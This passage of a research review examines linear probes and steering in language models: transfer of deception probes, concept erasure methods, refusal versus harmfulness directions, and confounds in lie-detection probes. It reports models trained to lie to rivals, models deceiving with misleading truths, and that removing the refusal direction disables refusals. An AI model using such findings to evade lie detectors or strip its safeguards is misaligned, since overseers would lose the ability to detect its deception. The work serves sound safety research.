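Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with 98.0% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with 89.3% accuracy. Part of this gap exists because spontaneous deception is harder to detect. Even a probe trained on it reaches only 93.4%. Compared with probes trained on the type of deception being tested, those trained on instructed deception reached 96% of the accuracy and those trained on spontaneous deception reached 98%. The difference is larger in AUROC, where probes trained on instructed deception achieved 87% of the possible improvement over chance, and those trained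 on spontaneous deception achieved nearly all of it.

Differences in labelling may explain some of the remaining asymmetry. In the instructed setting, Luikham labelled a response as deceptive if the prompt had requested deception, so a probe could succeed by detecting the request. The spontaneous setting has no such request, and another language model labelled the responses. Luikham suggests that these noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting, or that the traces of spontaneous deception are subtler and a probe that learns them generalises better.

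In the steering experiments, the asymmetry was reversed, with directions from instructed deception usually having the larger effect, most clearly on fabrication. On prompts that gave the model a reason to deceive, the average fabrication score was 6 out of 100 without steering, 46 with the spontaneous direction added, and 85 with the instructed direction added. The spontaneous direction had the larger effect on omission (leaving out relevant facts), raising the score to 88, compared with 76 for the instructed direction.

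When Luikham computed directions from response tokens at layer 35, those from the two settings had plain cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.01. Luikham reasonably interprets this as a shared component, though that component could be as general as saying what the prompt favours.

At the last token of the prompt, the cosines fell to 0.05 and 0.01. Yet directions from this token in layers 19 to 32 worked best for steering, and directions from either setting could increase deception in the other. If the directions are as close to perpendicular in those layers as they are at layer 35, very different changes to the activations can produce the same behaviour. In that case, low similarity between directions is weak evidence that they have separate effects on the output.

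### Uneven transfer and the choice of training prompts

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) interpreted uneven transfer as evidence that deception comes in distinct kinds. They trained probes on factual statements that followed either an honest or a dishonest prompt, then tested them on ten deception datasets. The standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. They also used prompt pairs about particular types of deception, and choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

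Natarajan and colleagues chose the best prompt pair after seeing the test scores, so part of the improvement is luck, although experiments on synthetic data also favoured matched prompts. A more basic problem is that the results depended mostly on the prompt pair, which accounted for 71% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes. The layer and the choice of facts accounted for less than 3% each. Two prompts can differ in tone or in the role they assign as well as in honesty, and a probe can learn any of these differences. If a probe trained on one pair fails to transfer, the failure may therefore be specific to that pair. Natarajan and colleagues would need several wordings for each type of deception to separate the effect of the type from the effect of the wording.

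In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found two clusters among five sycophancy datasets. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, which might mean the model represents two kinds of sycophancy.

The test sets contained only 22 to 40 examples. With 40 balanced examples, a probe with no information would usually have an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68, and with 22 the range is wider. Three of the five datasets also come from the same benchmark, so similarities in source or format could produce clusters.

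Mahadik and Skapars then recorded activations while the model played characters such as a flatterer, a people pleaser and a blunt adviser. They found the three directions along which these characters varied most and trained new probes using only the activations' positions along those directions. These probes transferred better between the clusters, so the sycophancy datasets must have had something in common that the original probes missed, as Ying and colleagues' argument would predict. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct states in the model or result from their method.

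### From one model to another

A direction from one model can't be applied directly to another, because their activations may have different lengths and their coordinates have unrelated meanings. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, solved this with a linear map. They ran two models on the same neutral texts and used regression to predict model A's activations from model B's:

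$$h_A\approx M h_B+b.$$

Substituting $h_A\approx Mh_B+b$ into the probe's score gives $w_A\cdot h_A\approx(M^\top w_A)\cdot h_B+w_A\cdot b$. So $M^\top w_A$ is a probe for model B, obtained without any labelled activations from B.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment among a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The transferred probes' improvement over chance was 81 to 91% of that achieved by the target model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

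These scores are high for a map fitted without the concepts, which suggests that the models organise much of their information in similar ways. But both models process the same text, so a confound that both encode will transfer as easily as the intended concept. For example, if a truthfulness probe detects cautious wording in model A, its counterpart in model B can detect it too.

Transfer between models can also fail when the information is present. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the larger model, using the same features, restored their accuracy, so the larger model's activations contained information that the map between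 the models had lost.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. This gives comparable lists of 48 numbers for any model, so Nyoma did not need to fit a map between models. Lie probes transferred among three small models from different families with an average AUROC of 0.93. When the test also changed how the prompt elicited the lies, from a fiction game to a bluffing game, the average was 0.82.

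The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. AUROCs for transfer involving the third model, Phi-3, fell sharply, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma couldn't determine whether prompt length or the filler was responsible for the drop.

### From one language to another

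Nyoma found that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even after the padding, and describes this as the best-controlled evidence for a common geometry of deception. But the padding controls only for length. The lie prompts still included a request to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were direct questions. A probe that detected this request would also transfer if the model represents the request similarly in each language. A control in which the model plays the same game but answers truthfully would help show whether the probe detects deception or the request to play a game.

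In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained to recognise grammatical English sentences transferred to six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese. They generally outperformed judgments based on the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. The paper suggests this is because English dominates the models' training data.

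*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes transfer among six languages in five models. Fewer probes succeeded across languages than within one, and the size of this gap varied widely between models. Some features of grammaticality therefore seem common to several languages, but a probe for one language can't replace probes for the others. Training a probe on several languages at once would show whether one direction works for all of them, though that direction could again be a sum of separate ones.

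### The empathy study

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, reported that empathy directions don't carry over between models. Cadile trained probes on three models to separate replies that put a person's distress first from replies that focused on a task. At its best layer, each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on 30 test examples. But when the probes scored the same 12 texts, the Phi-3 scores had a correlation of only −0.06 with the Qwen scores and 0.18 with the scores from Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training.

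Cadile attributes this disagreement to each model representing empathy in its own coordinates. That can't be the reason, because each probe was applied only to activations from the model it was trained on. Probes applied this way can agree even if the models' coordinates differ.

The probes may have learned different properties of the training texts. Cadile notes that even the Phi-3 probe seemed to measure a lack of focus on the task more than the presence of empathy. The weak correlation of 0.18 could also be due to chance. With 12 texts, its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the study can't exclude fairly strong agreement. To test whether the directions transfer, Cadile could fit a map on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, and score several hundred passages with the transferred probes.

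## Experiments that remove or add a concept's direction

Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by removing information about the concept from the activations, or adding more of it, and observing the output.

### Projecting out a direction

The simplest removal is projection. If $\hat r$ is a direction of length 1, projection subtracts the part of an activation $h$ that lies along it:

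$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

For $h=(2,1)$ and $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$, the dot product $\hat r\cdot h$ is 2, so $h'=(2,1)-2\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,-0.6)$. The component of $h'$ along $\hat r$ is $0.48-0.48=0$. The same calculation gives 0 for every other activation, so the probe that supplied the direction can no longer tell activations apart.

After a probe's direction is projected out, a new probe trained on what remains may still do better than chance. In the two-voxel example from brain imaging, $x_1=s+2n$ and $x_2=n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise. Suppose $s$ is 1 for fear passages and −1 for an equal number of neutral ones, and $n$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probe $x_1-2x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Projecting out its direction leaves $(0.8s+2n,\;0.4s+n)$, which still depends on $s$, and a new linear probe is right 66% of the time.

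In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step, each time training a new probe on the projected vectors and projecting out its direction, until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class. On vectors for words associated with men or women, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

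### Erasing a concept in one step

Iterated projection can remove far more than the concept. In the two-voxel example, the second round leaves $(0,0)$, so it removes the noise too. In a real network, that "noise" may be information about something else.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Researchers therefore only need to make these averages equal to prevent linear prediction of a concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection based on class averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of iterated projection, and changed the relations between other words less.

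The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between their means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the activations, assumed invertible. Then

$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction estimates how much of the mean difference an activation contains, after allowing for correlated noise. The formula subtracts that amount, which in the example is exactly $(s,0)$.

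| Method | What remains | Best new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(s+2n,\;n)$ | 100% |
| One projection | $(0.8s+2n,\;0.4s+n)$ | 66% |
| Two rounds of projection | $(0,\;0)$ | 50% |
| LEACE | $(2n,\;n)$ | 50% |

LEACE's guarantee still allows some linear probes to find the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can have an AUROC different from 0.5 even when the class means are equal. The four points that no straight line can fully separate already have equal class means, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, and both a straight line and a quadratic probe would still classify them better than guessing.

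### Amnesic probing

Ravichander and colleagues had already found that networks retain properties that their tasks don't need. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a language model uses the properties that probes can decode. They used iterated projection to remove six grammatical or semantic properties from the last layer of BERT, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

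| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
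| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high rate because the model could see the word it had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy much more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although probes could detect those boundaries with accuracy far above chance.

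Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence is weak. To remove grammatical relations, they removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves almost nothing whichever directions are chosen. When they hid the word from the model, removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 4.7%, just as removing grammatical relations did.

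There was almost no correlation (0.09) between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result adds little evidence. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because one clear case is enough to show that decodable information can go unused.

The conclusion that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing information about phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy. BERT may therefore use this information earlier and still have it in the last layer, because the residual stream can carry it forward.

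The removal method also affects which layer seems important. *LEACE* reports a repetition of the part-of-speech experiment in which 20 rounds of iterated projection removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while the LEACE method removed only 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11. The LEACE method's result is the better guide, because removing 360 dimensions also removes a great deal besides part of speech.

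### Adding a direction

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations, so that $h'=h+\alpha v$, and look for a corresponding change in the output. Even the direction of an accurate probe is often a poor choice for $v$.

In the two-voxel example, the perfect probe has weights $(1,-2)$. Adding $(1,-2)$ to an activation raises $s=x_1-2x_2$ by 5 but lowers the noise, $n=x_2$, by 2. Adding the direction of the mean difference, $(1,0)$, raises $s$ by 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged. The probe's second weight cancels the noise when the probe reads $s$, but adding that weight to the activation changes the noise itself.

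Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes. With $\Sigma_W$ as the average covariance within a class, their directions are proportional to

$$(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects strongly for noise, and a very large one gives the mean difference. The researchers adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise a direction could perform better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 cases, covering three models, two concepts and ten layers, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing.

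The mean difference wasn't always the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect at the main layer, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a larger gap when steering Llama-3.1-8B toward one of two conflicting formatting instructions. The direction that best separated the two cases scored 0.156 on the study's measure of successful steering. The average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, scored 0.530, possibly because averaging cancelled out what was specific to each kind.

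A probe's direction can still affect the output more than a random one does. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly tiny changes to an activation would affect the model's error in predicting the next token. They compared the share of this sensitivity that lay along a probe's directions with the share for probes trained on random labels. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the real probes had the larger share in 90% of measurements after the first 64 training steps. For part of speech, the sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while the probe's accuracy rose and stayed high. The output's dependence on a probe's directions can therefore change while the probe's score stays constant.

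### What a dissociation shows

To test whether two concepts share a mechanism, researchers can change each one and measure the effects on both. Suppose steering with a fear direction changes how a model continues frightening stories but not angry ones, and steering with an anger direction does the reverse. The mechanisms must then be at least partly separate, though they may share some steps, such as recognising that a character is upset, before or after the point where the researchers intervened.

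| Effect of changing A on B | Effect of changing B on A | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partly separate mechanisms |
| Yes | No | A may be an input to B |
| Yes | Yes | A shared component, or one of several alternatives |

If changing each concept's direction affects the model's judgments of the other concept, that supports a shared mechanism but doesn't prove it. Both estimated directions may contain the same confound, as the directions for sarcasm and medicine did when both used a multiple-choice format. The two concepts may also affect the same output without sharing an earlier mechanism, which could be why Bertolazzi and colleagues could flip judgments of validity with a plausibility direction and judgments of plausibility with a validity direction. Or the change may be so large that it disrupts everything the model does, in which case changes of the same size along random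 directions would have a similar effect.

When researchers find no effect, they need to check that an effect was possible. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions that the models had answered wrongly. This raised the share of such replies by 18 to 44 percentage points where the original answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. If researchers measured B only on questions of the second kind, they could miss a real effect of A on B.

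### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open models. Removing the direction in which the averages differed largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

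These experiments justify calling it a refusal direction, but many people also took it to represent harmfulness. The post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* tests this reading of Arditi's work. The original comparison can't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including the models' mistakes, which were harmful instructions they accepted and harmless ones they refused. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed tokens that end the user's turn. They then checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those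 for refused harmful instructions or to those for accepted harmless ones.

| Instruction | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The activations grouped together by harmfulness at the first of the two tokens and by the model's response at the second. The difference between the group means gives a harmfulness direction at the first token and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between these directions. This alone is weak evidence that the concepts are separate, since activations at different tokens may differ for many reasons. Cases where the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one are more informative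 because they separate harmfulness from refusal in the data.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so steering at first seemed to show no difference between the two. The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" otherwise.

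| Request | No steering | Steering with harmfulness | Steering with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as baking a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Dangerous | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". It pushed the answer towards "No" instead, so the refusal and harmfulness directions have different functions in this task.

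Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that steering with the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm generally unchanged, but their task doesn't fully establish this. "No" is the answer for a harmless request, but it also often begins a refusal, so the refusal direction could make "No" more likely and hide a change in the judgment. Asking whether the request is safe, so that "No" means it could cause harm, would help separate the two explanations. Having the model answer with arbitrary letters would be better still.

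The models most likely assess harmfulness first and then use the result in deciding whether to refuse. This would explain why the harmfulness direction affects both the assessment and refusal, while the refusal direction seems to affect only refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that further training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed how the activations grouped by harmfulness, which supports this interpretation.

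They also used this grouping to detect harmful requests that the models did not refuse. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, their detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. So information about harm was often available in the model's activations even when it complied.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) extended the comparison to more layers and to the model's replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and became nearly perpendicular in the late layers. At layer 27, each concept's direction from the prompt resembled its direction from the reply, but the two concepts' directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. The general pattern also appeared in five model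 families.

A researcher might have reported one shared representation after examining only layer 12, or two after examining only layer 27. The similarity at layer 12 could reflect a shared component, but Chua and colleagues calculated both prompt directions from the same harmful and harmless requests, so harmfulness and refusal again varied together. For the replies, they calculated the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers. Both followed harmful requests, so the comparison controls for the request's harmfulness.

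The harmfulness and refusal scores also diverged on requests designed to get past refusals. Some of these requests produced a high harmfulness score and a low refusal score at the end of the prompt, while others produced the reverse. So neither score simply follows the other, though these observations don't show which of them the model used.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the two directions together on harmful requests. On average, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as before. This is useful for safety, but the training also included examples of explicit refusals, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of activating the directions together.

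A direction that separates harmful from harmless text may also form before a model learns to refuse, then gain more influence over the output later. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of an open language model, found that directions from late in the model's initial training had a modest effect on the final chat model, while directions from any stage of its later training as an assistant had a much stronger effect.

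### Damage to correlated concepts

Removing one concept can damage another concept correlated with it in the probe's training data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the first concept has its own coordinate, which alone would be enough to predict that concept with perfect accuracy.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for profession and one for gender, and a gender probe must separate $(0.5,1)$ and $(0.5,2)$ from $(-0.5,-1)$ and $(0.5,-2)$. The gender coordinate alone separates them perfectly, with the nearest points 1 unit from the boundary. The direction $(0.5,1)$, which also uses profession, is just as accurate and increases this distance to 1.12. Training that maximises the distance therefore gives this direction, and logistic regression approaches it if trained long enough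 without a penalty on large weights.

Projecting out $(0.5,1)$ turns $(0.5,2)$ into $(-0.4,0.2)$ and $(0.5,-2)$ into $(1.2,-0.6)$. Both people had a profession score of 0.5, but now one has −0.4 and the other 1.2. A classifier that used only the profession score would treat them differently because of their gender, which it previously ignored.

Kumar and colleagues apply this criticism to amnesic probing, since a fall in accuracy may come from damage to other information that the task needs. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, and they gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12-class version of part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the removal had destroyed other information. The 97.3% is higher than the original 94%, which indicates that retraining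 can itself raise accuracy, so the control is imperfect.

LEACE avoids the problem of a slanted probe, but correlations between concepts in the data still affect it. If most of the fear passages are also about animals, the difference between class means will reflect animals as well as fear. Researchers can balance the data or use a method such as SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes as removing the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

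The possibility of collateral damage weakens claims that two concepts share a representation much more than claims that their representations are separate. If removing the direction for fear also harms the model's handling of anger, collateral damage could be the cause. But it can't explain a result where the handling of anger stays intact.

### Later layers can restore what researchers remove

Removing a concept's direction may have no effect because later layers can recompute the information from other tokens or from non-linear traces in the same activation. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

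*LEACE* erases a concept at every layer in order, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier erasures have already changed. It measures the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, erasing part of speech raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on information in the part-of-speech directions.

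The size of the effect is harder to interpret. An older erasure method raised the same model's error to 3.24, so much of that increase must have come from damage unrelated to part of speech. LEACE raised the error of the largest Pythia model from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get by predicting tokens from their overall frequency, with no context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that, so erasing the information at every layer must have disrupted other computations too.

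### Steering along directions the model does not normally use

Steering can succeed even if the model never uses the direction on ordinary text. Suppose the output depends on $x_1+x_3$, but $x_3$ is 0 for every normal input. Adding 5 to $x_3$ will change the output as much as adding 5 to $x_1$, but removing $x_3$ from a normal input changes nothing because it is already 0. The steering experiment shows that $x_3$ can control the output, but for normal inputs the output depends only on $x_1$.

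Researchers can guard against this by keeping the change within the normal range of activations and by testing removal as well as addition. Arditi and colleagues did both for refusal, so their evidence that models use the direction is stronger than evidence from steering alone.

Adding and removing a direction can also lead to different conclusions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase language identity. The paper suggests that the direction is one useful part of a broader representation. If so, two concepts could have separate steering directions but share other parts of their representations, which steering experiments would not detect.

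## What a lie-detection probe responds to

A lie-detection probe, like the first refusal direction, may respond to something that was only correlated with its label in the data. Lie-detection probes are also the best-studied case of reverse inference in language models.

Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. In practice, a model "believes" whatever it consistently answers when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie.

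### Training on instructions to deceive

A common way to train a lie-detection probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, researchers take simple facts and insert each one as the model's reply to two prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so the training data might include activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false.

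This training set contains no lies. The replies are the same under both labels and only the instruction in the prompt differs, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the prompt mentions deception. Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 on more realistic tests, including one in which a model conceals insider trading.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often the instruction label matches what the model does. If a model lies in a share $h$ of replies under the honest instruction and $d$ under the deceptive one, the two labels agree in a share

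$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-h)+d\bigr]$$

of cases. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive gives 77.5% agreement. In a control experiment, probes could still separate the two instructions when the inserted replies didn't answer the question at all, and so contained nothing to lie about.

Other teams have models write their own lies, on instruction or under pressure. In such data, several properties tend to vary together with deception, but each can also vary independently of it.

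| Property | A case that separates it from deception |
|---|---|
| The statement is false | An honest mistake |
| The model believes it is false | A line of fiction |
| The model intends to mislead | A true but misleading answer, which deceives without a lie |
| The prompt asks for deception | A model that ignores the request and tells the truth |
| The model plays a dishonest role | A villain who happens to tell the truth |
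| The reply breaks an instruction | A truthful reply in the wrong format |

The third row matters in practice because some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, as Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. A probe that detects only falsehood would miss these statements.

### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks as probes on activations from a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes learned from true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. They classified statements about scientific facts, a topic left out of training, with 81 to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

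Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes had learned something that negation doesn't reverse. For example, a probe that detects whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would give a high score to both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

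A method that needs no labels did no better. It trains a probe to give a high score to either a statement or its negation and a low score to the other. The resulting probes mostly detected the word "not". At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, regardless of which were true. Their accuracy was 50 to 57%.

This failure seems to have come more from the training data than from the models. Bürger and colleagues separated truth from negation by training on both affirmative and negated statements, and *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. But Levinstein and Herrmann expected the problem to go beyond negation. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and those statements also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and socially acceptable to assert. A probe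 could detect any of these properties instead of truth, and ruling them all out would require a dataset with statements that nobody can label with confidence.

### When the truth is also the expected answer

Jayabahu built a game in which the expected answer can differ from the truth. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

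| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

After training with rewards, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model lied to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies, and its AUROC at the final layer was 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth in them.

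With allies, the secret bit and the expected answer are always equal, so a probe trained to predict one also predicts the other. With rivals, they are always opposite, so the ally-only probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit means it was tracking the expected answer, with an AUROC of 0.994.

The second probe couldn't have succeeded by combining the user's role with the expected answer, because the four rows of the table have the same structure as the four points that no straight line can separate. The activations must therefore also contain the bit in some other form, possibly copied from the prompt, which states it outright. In another version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, although this model lied to rivals only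 about half the time.

Training on allies alone doesn't always produce a probe for the expected answer. In a Llama model given one particular prompt, two probes scored perfectly on allies but 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The remedy requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying.

### Eight probes and fifteen personas

Role-play makes it harder to say what counts as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define lying relative to the beliefs of a model's default assistant character, so a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it.

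The dataset contains 8,916 replies from three models, half from the default assistant and half from personas such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. In the first test, each reply appears after the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the persona. In the second, the true and false replies both appear after the persona's prompt.

Three further tests set truth against one other property at a time:

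- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

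The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as less honest than false ones.

| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
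| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Proposed replacement | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction-trained probe falls to about chance when both replies share a prompt, as one would expect if it mainly detects the prompt. On compliance, the most damaging test, only one of the earlier probes scored above 0.5, and it scored 0.000 on persona belief. The rest gave a correct answer in the wrong brackets a higher dishonesty score than a wrong answer in the right brackets.

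The replacement is an ordinary logistic regression trained on affirmative statements, negated statements, and questions where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. For those questions, the training set includes both the right and the wrong answer, labelled by correctness, so true answers no longer coincide with obedient ones. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove those confounds. Its score of 0.976 under a shared persona prompt is more informative because the training data contained no such personas.

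That score also shows that Llama's activations distinguish true from false claims even while the model is playing a role, so the earlier probes failed because of their training data. Other confounds probably remain. On a Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on likelihood, persona belief and compliance but scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, and nobody has identified the cause.

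### Telling lies from role-play

The replacement probe detects false statements, including those a model makes while playing a character. It succeeds on the persona tests by flagging what the flat-earther persona says. For anyone who wants to know whether a model is trying to deceive its user, many of these detections would be false positives.

The instruction-trained probe has a different problem when the model plays a role. Natarajan and colleagues found that it often flagged harmless fiction. In another example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and encouraged it to leave out damaging information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about outright lies classified it as honest.

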